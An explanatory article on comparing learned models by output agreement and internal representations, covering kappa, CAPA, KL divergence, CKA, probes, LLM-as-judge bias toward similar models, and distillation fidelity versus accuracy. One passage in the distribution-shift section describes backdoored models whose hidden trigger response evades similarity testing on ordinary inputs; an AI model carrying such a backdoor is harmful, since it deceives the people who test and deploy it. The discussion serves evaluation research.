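# Comparing learned models by the similarity of their outputs or internal representations, and where the measures mislead

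## What is being compared when two models are called similar?

A trained model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, called weights, which a training procedure has fixed by working through examples. Researchers often compare two such models to see how alike they are. They may compare a large model with a small one that learned from it, an original with its compressed copy, or two language models from different companies. Sometimes they compare a model with a patch of a monkey's visual cortex. The result is usually a number. Some of these numbers measure how often the two systems give the same output, and others measure how alike their internal activity is while they process the same inputs.

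Both kinds of similarity score take fairly little compute and are easy to put in a table, so people are tempted to judge a model's quality by them. A model that scores as very similar to a good model is sometimes good too, but not always. To see when it isn't, one has to know what the scores compare.

### Layers, activations and outputs

Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of the measures in use, describe a neural network as a chain of functions,

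$$f = f^{(L)} \circ f^{(L-1)} \circ \dots \circ f^{(1)},$$

where each $f^{(l)}$ is one layer. A layer takes in a list of numbers, transforms it, and passes another list to the next layer. The first layer receives the input: the pixels of a photo, say, or a text cut into tokens (words and fragments of words), each turned into numbers. The last layer produces the output. In an image classifier with ten categories, the output is ten probabilities that add up to one, and the category with the highest probability is the model's answer. A language model's output has the same form with a much longer list: a probability, for every token in its vocabulary, that this token comes next.

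Each number that a layer passes on is the activation of one neuron. Suppose a researcher feeds 1,000 photos through a network and records the activations of a layer with 512 neurons, one row per photo. The resulting table of 1,000 rows and 512 columns is that layer's representation of those photos. In general, $N$ inputs and $D$ neurons give a matrix $R \in \mathbb{R}^{N \times D}$. Here "representation" means only this table of activations, whereas in philosophy and psychology it means something that stands for something in the world. The table depends on both the layer and the inputs, so the same layer gives a different matrix for other photos.

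Researchers sometimes have to choose how to turn each input's activations into one row. Many image networks arrange their activations in grids, which researchers flatten into a single list. A language model produces a separate list for every token of a text, so researchers must decide which to keep. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, keep the last token's list.

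The outputs form a matrix as well, with one row per input and one column per possible answer. The columns have fixed meanings, so if column three is "cat" for one classifier, it is "cat" for the other, and one can compare the two matrices entry by entry. In hidden layers, neuron 17 of one network has no natural counterpart in another, and the two layers may not even have the same number of neurons. Shuffling a layer's neurons and adjusting the next layer's weights to match leaves every output unchanged. So anyone who compares hidden layers must first decide which differences to ignore, and measures such as centred kernel alignment (CKA) differ in which ones they ignore.

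Functional similarity is how alike the outputs of two models are on the same inputs, and representational similarity is how alike two representations are under a chosen measure. Many functional comparisons require only sending inputs to a model and collecting its outputs, while a representational comparison requires access to the model's internals to record its representations.

### Behaviour, inner workings and ability

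People use similarity scores to answer at least three questions, which are best kept separate: whether two models behave alike, whether they work alike internally, and whether they are equally capable.

Functional similarity compares how two models behave, but only on the inputs tested. The simplest score is agreement, the share of inputs on which both models give the same answer. KL divergence, a finer measure, compares the full probability distributions, so it reflects differences in confidence even when the answers are the same.

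Representational similarity is the usual evidence about inner workings, but it is indirect. Activations are intermediate results, and two different procedures can produce the same intermediate results on every input tested, then differ on the next one. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) argue that this is a problem for attempts to explain a network by breaking it into simpler parts, because a simplified stand-in can use rough heuristics to reproduce the activations almost perfectly and still be a different algorithm. They want a measure that doesn't depend on the sampled inputs, stays the same under any change that leaves the network's function untouched, and is practical to compute for large models. In their view, ordinary networks don't appear to allow a measure with all three properties, so they compare weights in networks built from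 specially chosen components.

Models can also be compared by capability, which is how well they do on tasks where success is defined without reference to another model, such as matching an answer key, writing a program that runs, or winning a game. Klabunde and colleagues list the difference between two models' accuracies among the functional similarity measures, reasonably, since accuracy is computed from outputs. They also warn that a single number per model leaves out a lot. Two models with equal accuracy can behave very differently. If each gets 70 questions right out of 100, they may be right on the same 70, or they may share only 40 correct answers, with exactly one of them right on each of the other 60.

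Inferring equal ability from similar outputs seems safer than the reverse, because two models with identical outputs on every possible input are equally good at anything that can be scored from outputs. But nobody tests every possible input, and similarity scores are rarely perfect, so anyone making this inference has to account for both gaps.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024), a study of compressed language models, distinguishes capability metrics from distance metrics. Capability metrics include accuracy and perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text (lower is better). Distance metrics compare a model with another model. They include KL divergence from the original and the number of flips, which are items whose correctness changes between the original and its altered copy. Counting flips requires an answer key, but the total is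 still a distance because it doesn't show whether the copy is better or worse. A copy that corrected ten of the original's mistakes and introduced none would have ten flips, the same number as a copy that only changed ten correct answers to wrong ones.

That isn't a defect if one cares about distance. Dutta and colleagues argue that a compressed model should be a drop-in replacement that users don't notice, so one should check how close it is to the original. Fidelity is the general term for how closely a model's outputs match those of a designated reference model.

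### What the scores are for

Distillation is the other setting where fidelity matters. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), a survey covering machine learning, neuroscience and cognitive science, describes how a small student network learns to match a larger teacher's output probabilities, or the geometry of its representations, instead of learning from the labels alone. A fidelity score checks whether the student matches the teacher. Compression starts from a finished model and reduces the memory or computation needed to run it, for instance by quantization (storing the numbers with less precision) or pruning (deleting weights). Both distillation and compression have an obvious reference model, but people also want the new model to be good, so they confuse that question with whether it matches the reference.

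Similarity measures are also used to trace a model's origin. Many developers publish their models' weights, and someone else can train them a little further and present the result as their own. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, describe tracing a model's origin as a governance challenge that metadata alone cannot settle. *REEF* (2024) applies CKA to the representations of a suspect model and its possible ancestor, and treats a high score as a sign of descent. *Stemma* (2026) is one of a family of methods that need only black-box access. Its evaluation gives special weight to false alarms, because a mistaken claim of origin can have legal and reputational consequences.

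Tang and colleagues state two conditions for inferring shared origin from representational similarity. The measure must reliably capture that similarity, and the similarity must be specific to shared origin. Similar conditions apply to other inferences. To infer ability from similarity, for example, one needs a reliable measure, and similarity must go with ability rather than with something else the two models have in common. A better formula can improve reliability, but it can't by itself make similarity specific to the property of interest.

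Researchers also use the scores to study what training produces. They compare wide networks with deep ones, networks trained with and without labels, the same network early and late in training, or networks that differ only in their random starting values. These studies measure similarity without aiming for it. Sometimes less similarity is better, because people who pool the predictions of several models want models that differ.

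Neuroscientists also compare networks with brains, by showing the same pictures to an animal and a network and checking whether the two respond alike. Measurements from electrodes, brain scanners and artificial neurons have no variables in common, so representational similarity analysis (RSA) first makes a table for each system showing how differently it responds to every pair of pictures, and then correlates the tables. In 2008 Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues used RSA to compare monkeys and humans in the inferotemporal cortex, a region involved in recognizing objects. When a network replaces one of the species, the aim is normally to find a good model of the brain region, which is a separate matter from how well the network performs its task.

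### Saturation and distribution shift

A measure saturates when its scores are so close to one end of the scale that it can no longer distinguish different models. Suppose a company makes three compressed copies of an arithmetic model and compares each with the original on sums of two-digit numbers. All three copies agree with the original on every sum. On ten-digit multiplications, one copy still works and the other two produce garbage. The agreement scores on the sums were correct, but they couldn't show this difference because all three were already at the maximum.

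The problem in this example comes from the inputs, though a scoring formula can also push scores towards their maximum whatever the inputs. Klabunde and colleagues caution that high functional similarity on one set of inputs may only mean that the inputs were easy, and that unfamiliar inputs tend to amplify differences between models. This problem is called distribution shift, a change between the inputs a model was trained or compared on and those it receives later. It can happen when a hospital buys a new scanner whose images look different from those in the test set, or when users start writing in a language that nobody tested.

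The worst case is a backdoor, a hidden response that someone has trained a model to give only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a small mark in the corner of an image. On ordinary images, the tampered model can look the same as a clean one. Muttenthaler and colleagues recommend measuring similarity on inputs as diverse as possible, ideally both natural and controlled ones, and then testing on categories held back from the comparison. This is good advice, but no finite test set can rule out a trigger that nobody thought to include.

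### Misranking and rank correlation

A measure misranks models when it orders them differently than their ability would. For example, a teacher model could get 80 of 100 multiple-choice questions right and have two students. Student A gives the teacher's answer on 90 questions, of which the teacher got 72 right and 18 wrong. It misses the other ten, so its accuracy is 72%. Student B gives the teacher's answer on 82 questions, 78 of them right and 4 wrong, and correctly answers 12 more that the teacher missed, so its accuracy is 90%. Fidelity to the teacher ranks A first, even though B is much more accurate.

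With more than a few models, researchers summarize this kind of match or mismatch with a rank correlation. They sort the models by each number and compare the two orders. The common version, Spearman's, is 1 when the orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. If the two orders of five models differ only by a swap of two neighbours, the value is 0.9. Because only the order counts, the relation between the two numbers needn't be a straight line. Dutta and colleagues use it to check whether KL divergence and flips order compressed models in the same way, and researchers often use it in RSA to compare tables of dissimilarities.

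A high rank correlation between similarity score and ability can hide the score's failure to rank the usable models correctly. Suppose five of ten compressed copies of a model are wrecked and five are usable. The score places every wrecked copy below every usable one and orders the wrecked copies perfectly, but it orders the usable ones exactly backwards. The rank correlation is still about 0.76, yet anyone using the score to choose among the usable copies would pick the worst. Interpreting the correlation therefore requires knowing which models were included and how far apart they were in ability.

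### Tracking a different ability, and what probes add

A high similarity score can also reflect a real similarity other than the one of interest. Suppose a bank has a model that reads customers' letters and wants to know whether a new one is as good at spotting fraud. Half the letters are in English and half in French. In both models the activations fall into two clusters, one per language, so the models largely agree on which letters are alike and the representational score is high. Only a handful of letters involve fraud, and they barely affect the score, so the bank still doesn't know whether the new model spots fraud as well as the old one.

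Natural data has many such coincidences. Muttenthaler and colleagues give the example of shape and texture, which go together in ordinary photos, where a cat-shaped thing usually has fur. A system that recognizes objects by shape and one that uses texture can therefore look more alike on photos than they are.

One way to test for a specific property is to train a probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's activations as input. The bank would leave each model unchanged, record its activations on letters that staff have already marked as fraudulent or honest, train the probe on some of these activations, and test it on the rest. Alain and Bengio (2016) used linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, an early and influential example of the method. Linear probes can do little more than take a weighted sum of the activations and draw a line between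 the classes.

Linear probes are deliberately simple. As Alain and Bengio point out, a layer can't add information about the input that the layer before it lacked. The pixels of a photo already contain whatever is needed to decide whether it shows a lion. Later layers rearrange that information until a simple classifier can use it, and a linear probe tests how far this has gone at a given layer. A failed linear probe therefore doesn't prove the information is absent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that a more flexible probe may recover structure that a linear one misses.

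Good probe performance also needs careful interpretation. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, observes that people have taken it to show different things, such as the quality of a representation or how easily information can be extracted from it, and that what follows from it is less obvious. In particular, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) stresses, a successful probe doesn't show that the model itself relies on the information. The bank's probe might find fraud in activations that the model's own final layer doesn't use.

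Probe accuracy is nonetheless a kind of capability measure, because it is scored against labels rather than another model. But it measures what the layer and the probe can do together, so the bank would still have to check whether the new model flags the fraudulent letters by itself.

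## How is agreement between outputs measured, and what does it say about ability?

Agreement depends only on each model's top-1 answer, the one to which it gives the highest probability. Over $N$ inputs, it is

$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\{\hat{y}_i = \hat{y}'_i\}.$$

Here $\hat{y}_i$ and $\hat{y}'_i$ are the two models' answers to input $i$, and $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 when it is false. The disagreement rate is $1-A$. Computing $A$ does not require labelled inputs, because the formula does not use the correct answers. For the same reason, a wrong answer that both models give raises $A$ as much as a correct one.

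### The accuracy bound

Agreement does give one guarantee about ability: on the same inputs, two accuracies can't differ by more than the disagreement rate. To see why, let both models be right on a share $a$ of the items, only the first on a share $b$, only the second on a share $c$, and neither on the rest. The accuracies are $a+b$ and $a+c$. Wherever exactly one model is right, the two answers must differ, so $b+c$ is at most the disagreement rate, and

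$$|\text{acc}_1-\text{acc}_2| = |b-c| \le b+c \le 1-A.$$

Klabunde and colleagues state the same fact in terms of disagreement. The smallest disagreement two models can have is the difference between their error rates.

In practice the guarantee is often weak. If a reference model has 70% accuracy and a new model agrees with it on 85% of items, the new model's accuracy can be anywhere from 55% to 85%. It is 55% if every disagreement falls on a question the reference got right, and 85% if every disagreement corrects one of the reference's mistakes. A second candidate that agrees with the reference on 95% of items must score between 65% and 75%, so it could be up to 20 percentage points better or worse than the first. The bound becomes useful at 99% agreement, where the new model must score between 69% and 71%.

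A similar argument shows when agreement can substitute for accuracy. A model's accuracy is its agreement with the answer key. Its agreement with a reference can differ from that only on items the reference gets wrong, so the two numbers differ by at most the reference's error rate. The gap is at most two points if the reference is right 98% of the time, but can reach 30 points if it is right 70% of the time. But people mostly want a substitute for an answer key on hard tasks, where no nearly perfect reference exists.

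### Correcting for chance

Accurate models agree a lot simply because they are accurate. Two models with 90% accuracy and unrelated mistakes are both right on 81% of items. Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced error consistency in 2020 to remove this effect when comparing image classifiers with people. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from the same formula:

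$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = \text{acc}_1\,\text{acc}_2 + (1-\text{acc}_1)(1-\text{acc}_2).$$

The observed term $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of items on which both models are right or both are wrong. If one model is a compressed copy of the other, the remaining items are the flips. The expected term $c_{\text{exp}}$ is what that share would be if the two models' mistakes were unrelated. The measure is Cohen's kappa, a statistic for agreement between human raters, applied to correctness instead of to the answers. It is 1 when the models are right and wrong on the same items, 0 when the observed share equals the expected share, and negative when the observed share is smaller.

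Two pairs of models show what the correction does:

| | Both models at 90% accuracy | Both models at 60% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 87% | 52% |
| Exactly one right | 6% | 16% |
| Both wrong | 7% | 32% |
| Correctness matches ($c_{\text{obs}}$) | 94% | 84% |
| Expected by chance ($c_{\text{exp}}$) | 82% | 52% |
| Kappa | 0.12 / 0.18 ≈ 0.67 | 0.32 / 0.48 ≈ 0.67 |

Both pairs of models have a kappa of 0.67, although one pair is right 1.5 times as often as the other. Kappa doesn't show whether the models are accurate, because its correction is designed to remove the effect of accuracy.

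It doesn't take it out completely. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, show that if two accuracies differ by $d$, then

$$\kappa \le \frac{(1-d)^2}{1+d^2}.$$

If two models' accuracies differ by 30 points, kappa can't exceed 0.45, even if the stronger model is right everywhere the weaker one is. A low kappa may therefore reflect only a difference in ability. The inequality also loosely limits the accuracy gap for a given kappa, so at a kappa of 0.67 the accuracies can differ by at most about 17 points.

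Qian and colleagues found in a simulation that shared bias also affects kappa. When they shifted two observers' decision thresholds so that both favoured the same category, kappa changed strongly, but the correlation between the evidence behind the two observers' decisions stayed the same. Two classifiers can therefore look alike because both answer "cat" when in doubt.

### Using the probabilities

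Error consistency treats any two wrong answers as a match. Two models that fail on the same half of a test get a kappa of 1 even if they never choose the same wrong option. It also leaves out confidence. KL divergence covers both. For one input, with probabilities $P(o)$ from the reference and $Q(o)$ from the other model for each option $o$,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_o P(o)\,\ln\frac{P(o)}{Q(o)},$$

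and researchers average this over the inputs. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes the value, so one has to state which model is the reference.

Goel and colleagues use two examples to show why probabilities matter. If one model gives two options 51% and 49%, and another gives them 49% and 51%, the top answers differ but the KL divergence is only about 0.0008. If the first model instead gives 99% and 1%, and the second gives 51% and 49%, the top answers match but the divergence is about 0.62.

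A small KL divergence between two models' outputs does not guarantee similar accuracy. Suppose the first option is always correct, both models give the near-tied probabilities on every question, and each picks its most probable option. One model then scores 100% and the other 0%. If the models instead draw their answers at random according to their probabilities, Pinsker's inequality limits the gap between their expected accuracies to $\sqrt{\bar{D}/2}$, where $\bar{D}$ is the average KL divergence. An average of 0.02 allows a gap of up to 10 percentage points.

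KL divergence has no correction for accuracy either. Goel and colleagues point out that strong models tend to have similar distributions just because they put most of their probability on the correct options. They designed Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA) to combine the probabilities with a chance correction. Its observed term is the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own distribution, averaged over the questions:

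$$c^{p}_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{o} p_1(o\mid i)\,p_2(o\mid i).$$

For the chance term, let $\bar{p}_1$ and $\bar{p}_2$ be the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. Goel and colleagues imagine two unrelated models that give the correct option these probabilities on every question and spread the rest evenly over the wrong options. If every question has $K$ options, such models would agree at a rate of

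$$c^{p}_{\text{exp}} = \bar{p}_1\bar{p}_2 + \frac{(1-\bar{p}_1)(1-\bar{p}_2)}{K-1}.$$

CAPA then has the same form as kappa:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c^{p}_{\text{obs}}-c^{p}_{\text{exp}}}{1-c^{p}_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Their worked example has two questions with two options each. The first model gives option A a probability of 90% on the first question and 80% on the second, and the second model gives it 70% and 60%. The correct answer is A on the first question and B on the second. Both models choose A both times, so they get the same question right and the same question wrong, and error consistency is 1. For CAPA, the observed term is 0.61. Each model gives the correct option an average probability of 0.55, so the chance term is about 0.505 and the score is 0.21.

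That large drop comes entirely from the models' uncertainty, which can even give a model a CAPA of 0 when it is compared with itself. If a model assigns 70% to the correct one of two options on every question, the observed term is $0.7^2+0.3^2=0.58$, and the chance term is also 0.58. Goel and colleagues note that the score approaches 1 only as the models become confident, and they regard this as a strength because it separates a confident match from an uncertain one. But it also means that two models can raise their CAPA by becoming more confident in the answers they already give. Replacing each distribution with 100% on the chosen option removes this effect, and with two options per question that version of CAPA is identical to error consistency.

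### Shared mistakes among language models

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to the common practice of using one language model to judge the answers of others. They used 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, that also make sense without the options. Nine judges marked the free-text answers of 39 models as right or wrong without an answer key. The CAPA scores and true accuracies came from the multiple-choice versions. Every judge tended to give higher marks to models more similar to it, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Some of the higher marks were deserved, because more accurate models also tended to be more similar to the judges. Controlling for accuracy reduced the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.65, but they remained statistically significant for all nine judges. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller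 Qwen2.5-7B as right, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% on the multiple-choice questions and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied a simpler kind of judging, in which the judge's own multiple-choice answers were the answer key. A model's judged accuracy was therefore exactly its agreement with the judge. A model gained a point whenever it shared one of the judge's mistakes and lost one whenever it was right where the judge was wrong. Scoring by agreement misranked models, because judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones.

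To measure how often models share mistakes, Kim and colleagues took the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. Among 71 models on HELM, a public leaderboard run by Stanford, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, it was 42%, compared with about 13% at random. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did pairs of accurate models, even with company and architecture held constant. One pair from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, chose the same wrong option 99.87% of the time, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

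Goel and colleagues found a similar trend with capability. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. CAPA was higher in the more accurate groups. Greater confidence alone could have raised it, but the version of CAPA without probabilities rose too, as did error consistency. The Jensen–Shannon distance, a symmetric relative of KL divergence, showed no clear trend. CAPA rose more steeply among models trained to follow instructions, perhaps because developers use similar data for that training. All the models in both studies date from before mid-2025, so the results don't establish that the pattern holds for the much stronger models of 2026.

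Multiple-choice questions might exaggerate how much models' errors overlap, because the test's author has written the tempting wrong answers. Numerical questions avoid this problem. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tests small models on Fermi estimation, where a model gives a rough figure for an unfamiliar quantity. The models tended to miss in the same direction on the same items, with a correlation between models of up to 0.83. The correlation was still 0.69 after subtracting a common trend related to the size of the quantity. Errors in the answer key explained little of this.

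### Whether the questions explain the overlap

Kim and colleagues caution that their own measure and CAPA both treat all wrong options alike, though some are closer to correct and better models may tend to choose those. They add that neither measure accounts for differences in question difficulty.

Differences in difficulty between questions can create a sizeable kappa on their own. Suppose two models each have a 95% chance of answering any question correctly in the easy half of a test and a 45% chance in the hard half, and their mistakes are independent within each half. Both models have 70% accuracy, so by the formula their correctness should match on 58% of items by chance. It actually matches on about 70.5%, because both usually succeed on the easy half, and kappa is 0.30.

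Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed HELM and Hugging Face results using item response theory, a method from psychological testing that estimates each test taker's ability and each item's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Excess agreement is any correlation that remains after accounting for these estimates. When the estimates included difficulty, the excess shrank substantially, and for some pairs of models it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

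Shared mistakes that seem to come from hard or misleading questions may instead come from misconceptions that the models share, and Jo and colleagues' method has no independent way to tell the two apart. It estimates a difficulty for every answer option, so if nearly all the models choose the same wrong option, it can attribute this to the option. A second experiment showed this problem. Jo and colleagues trained 40 random forests, which combine many decision trees, to predict whether people earn more than $50,000. Analysed alone, the forests seemed uncorrelated, because the analysis treated whatever they all got wrong as difficult. The correlation among them appeared as the researchers added other types of model that succeeded on some of those cases. OpenAI's models on HELM showed the same pattern when the analysis included models from other companies.

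Goel and colleagues did check whether question difficulty explains the trend with capability, and found average CAPA nearly constant from easy to hard questions, with a slight rise on the hardest. Jo and colleagues instead asked how much excess agreement there is. They found that the amount depends on the baseline and on which models are in the sample, so an excess-agreement figure means little without a description of both. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement.

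### Agreement on one test and behaviour on another

The accuracy bound holds only for the inputs used to measure agreement. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, showed that it can fail badly on other inputs. They trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies started from the same BERT weights and learned from the same dataset, MNLI. The copies differed only in the starting weights of a small classifier on top and in the order of the training examples.

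The copies were almost interchangeable on new MNLI examples, with accuracies from 83.6% to 84.8% and an average pair agreeing on 93.1% of the labels. All 100 copies were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples, and all were wrong on 526. McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, a dataset built to detect models that rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence follows from another if it uses the same words. This fails when the subject and object swap places. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On such examples, the copies' accuracies ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%.

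MNLI couldn't reveal the difference because the shortcut and a grasp of grammar lead to the same answer on most of its examples. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work on the same 100 models, which found that the copies relying on the shortcut and those that generalized better occupy separate regions of weight space where training error is low. But the copies performed fairly consistently on five of the six main categories in HANS, so changing the inputs doesn't always make similar models behave differently.

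BERT is small and old by present standards, but *MERGE* (2025) provides more recent evidence on the same task. It tests whether models that judge a sentence pair correctly still do so after a minimal change of wording. Most models fell below their original accuracy when an item counted as correct only if the model succeeded on more than about half of its variants. This confirms that scores on a standard test can overstate how well a model handles close relatives of its items. *MERGE* doesn't test whether models that agree on the original items disagree on the variants.

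Even a small share of unfamiliar inputs weakens the guarantee. If two models agree on 93.1% of familiar inputs, but a tenth of the inputs in use are of a kind on which nobody compared them, their accuracies in use could differ by up to $0.9\times6.9+10$, or about 16 percentage points, instead of 6.9.

The remedy is to measure agreement on the new inputs, which is fairly easy because it requires no labels. The best and worst BERT copies must have disagreed about whether the second sentence follows in at least 66% of the swapped pairs, so comparing their outputs on unlabelled swaps would have revealed this difference. The comparison would not have shown which copy was better, and two copies with accuracies near 0% would have agreed on almost every pair.

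## Does a student model that copies its teacher more closely perform better?

Knowledge distillation trains a student network to match a teacher, which may be a single network or an ensemble (several networks whose predictions are averaged). In some experiments, students that copy their teacher more closely perform better, while in others they perform worse. The result depends largely on what the student does with inputs that the teacher gets wrong.

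### How distillation works

The teacher first learns from labelled examples in the ordinary way. For any input it then computes one raw score per category, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$\sigma_k(z/\tau)=\frac{\exp(z_k/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}.$$

The number $\tau$ is the temperature. At $\tau=1$ the formula gives the model's normal probabilities, and higher values flatten them. Suppose a teacher gives a photo the logits 6 for "cat", 4 for "dog" and 0 for "truck". The probabilities are about 88%, 12% and 0.2% at $\tau=1$, and about 55%, 33% and 12% at $\tau=4$. An ordinary label would give only "cat", whereas these softened targets also show that the photo looks more like a dog than a truck.

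The student processes the same photo and produces its own logits $z_s$. Its loss, the number that training tries to reduce, combines two penalties:

$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}}=-\tau^2\sum_k \sigma_k(z_t/\tau)\,\log\sigma_k(z_s/\tau).$$

The label term penalizes the student for giving the correct category a low probability. The distillation term is smallest when the student's softened probabilities equal the teacher's. At $\tau=1$, it differs from the KL divergence only by a constant. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the true labels count. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues proposed this version of the method in 2015.

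### When fidelity and accuracy part

In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) distinguished fidelity, which is how closely the student matches the teacher, from generalization, which is how well the student predicts the correct labels of new data of the same kind. Later work relies on this distinction. They measured fidelity by top-1 agreement and KL divergence on test data. In their main experiments they set $\alpha$ to 0, so the students never saw a true label.

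Copying worked as expected on an easy task, reading handwritten digits. The teacher was a small network trained on only 200 examples, and it was right about 85% of the time. A student with the same architecture learned from the teacher's outputs on 60,000 digits and up to about 700,000 more handwritten characters. With enough examples, the student agreed with the teacher on over 99% of test digits and matched its accuracy, apart from chance variation.

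The result changed on CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 categories. The teacher and student had the same architecture, ResNet-56, a set-up called self-distillation. Stanton and colleagues enlarged the student's training set with up to 50,000 synthetic images. As they added images, the student agreed with its teacher on more of the test photos, though still fewer than 80%, and its accuracy fell. The student had been more accurate than its teacher with the smaller training sets, but it lost this advantage as it copied more closely. A perfect copy would have exactly the teacher's accuracy, so a student has to differ from its teacher on some photos to be more accurate.

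When the teacher was an ensemble of three such networks, the same enlargement raised fidelity and slightly improved accuracy. The ensemble was clearly better than a single network trained alone, so the student had more to gain from resembling it.

The student that copied its teacher more closely wasn't always more accurate. Stanton and colleagues split the CIFAR-100 training photos in half, trained teacher ensembles on one half, and distilled one student on that half and another on the unseen half. The student distilled on the unseen photos copied the teacher more closely but was less accurate. In a separate experiment with ensembles of up to 12 networks, student accuracy barely improved beyond four networks, although the teacher's accuracy and its agreement with the student kept rising.

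Among students of ensembles, the most faithful was always the best calibrated, meaning its stated confidence best matched how often it was right. Someone who wants a student to inherit properties like calibration has a reason to care about fidelity even if accuracy doesn't improve. For this reason, the position paper *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that a retained benchmark score shouldn't be the default evidence of successful distillation.

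Accurate models often agree even when neither has copied the other, so Stanton and colleagues also distilled a control student from a different teacher. The control student often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as that teacher's own student did, which means much of the measured fidelity didn't come from copying that particular teacher.

### Why students fall short of their teachers

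A student with the teacher's architecture has the capacity to match it perfectly. In one comparison, doubling a student's depth added only two or three points of agreement, and more varied training images helped modestly. Stanton and colleagues concluded that the main problem was optimization, because many students didn't match their teachers even on the images used for distillation. A smaller network, ResNet-20, agreed with a teacher of the same architecture on 79% of training images after 300 passes through the data and on only 83% after 5,000.

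A perfect solution existed, since a student with the teacher's own weights would match it exactly. One experiment started students from mixtures of those weights and random ones. With 25% teacher weights, training still settled on a poor solution, but with 37.5% it reached nearly 100% agreement. Training can therefore reach the teacher's solution if it starts close enough, but from a random start it settles somewhere else. Starting the student from the weights the teacher had *before* training made no difference to agreement, though it slightly raised the CKA similarity of their internal activations.

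Students deviate from their teachers in systematic ways. In *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023) compared students and teachers input by input in more than 20 settings with images and text. Most students exaggerated the teacher's confidence levels. Typically, the student was even less sure than the teacher on inputs where the teacher was unsure. In many of the language tasks, the student was more confident than the teacher on inputs where the teacher was confident.

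Their explanation starts from gradient descent, the usual training procedure, which learns strong patterns in the data sooner than weak ones. In linear regression, after time $t$ it has learned a share $1-e^{-\lambda t}$ of a pattern with strength $\lambda$. A student learns only a share of what its teacher learned, so its share of the original pattern is the product of the two. Suppose a strong pattern has $\lambda=1$, a weak one has $\lambda=0.1$, and each model trains for ten units of time. Both models learn nearly all of the strong pattern, but the teacher learns 63% of the weak one and the student only 40%. If the weak patterns are mostly noise, the student benefits from learning less of them. Nagarajan and colleagues proved the effect for linear regression and observed it in some simple neural networks, so it is a plausible but not established explanation for larger ones.

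*On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) derives bounds on the generalization gap, the difference between a model's performance on its training data and on new data. Under these bounds, a student that stays close to its teacher has a similar gap. If the teacher's gap is large, a student can make its own much smaller only by moving further from the teacher.

### What it costs to copy mistakes

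A little arithmetic shows when fidelity and accuracy must move together. Let $p$ be the teacher's accuracy, $C$ the share of its correct answers that the student also gives, and $W$ the share of its wrong answers that the student repeats. Let $R$ be the share of the teacher's mistakes on which the student is right. Then

$$\text{fidelity}=pC+(1-p)W,\qquad \text{accuracy}=pC+(1-p)R,\qquad R\le 1-W.$$

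Suppose the teacher is right 80% of the time and the student has $C=0.9$, $W=0.5$ and $R=0.3$. The student's fidelity is 82% and its accuracy is 78%. If $C$ rises to 0.95, both go up by four points. If $W$ rises to 0.8 instead, fidelity goes up by six points, but $R$ can be at most 0.2, so accuracy drops by at least two points.

In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) studied which kind of agreement between student and teacher increases with distillation. They trained over 4,000 models on images, audio and text. As controls, they trained some models on the labels alone, with the examples in a different order from the teacher's, and distilled others from a fake teacher that gave every category the same probability. The fake teacher often produced the largest improvements in accuracy, which suggests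 that much of the benefit came from softer targets rather than from information specific to the real teacher. Where the real teacher clearly influenced its students, their agreement with it rose more on its wrong answers than on its right ones.

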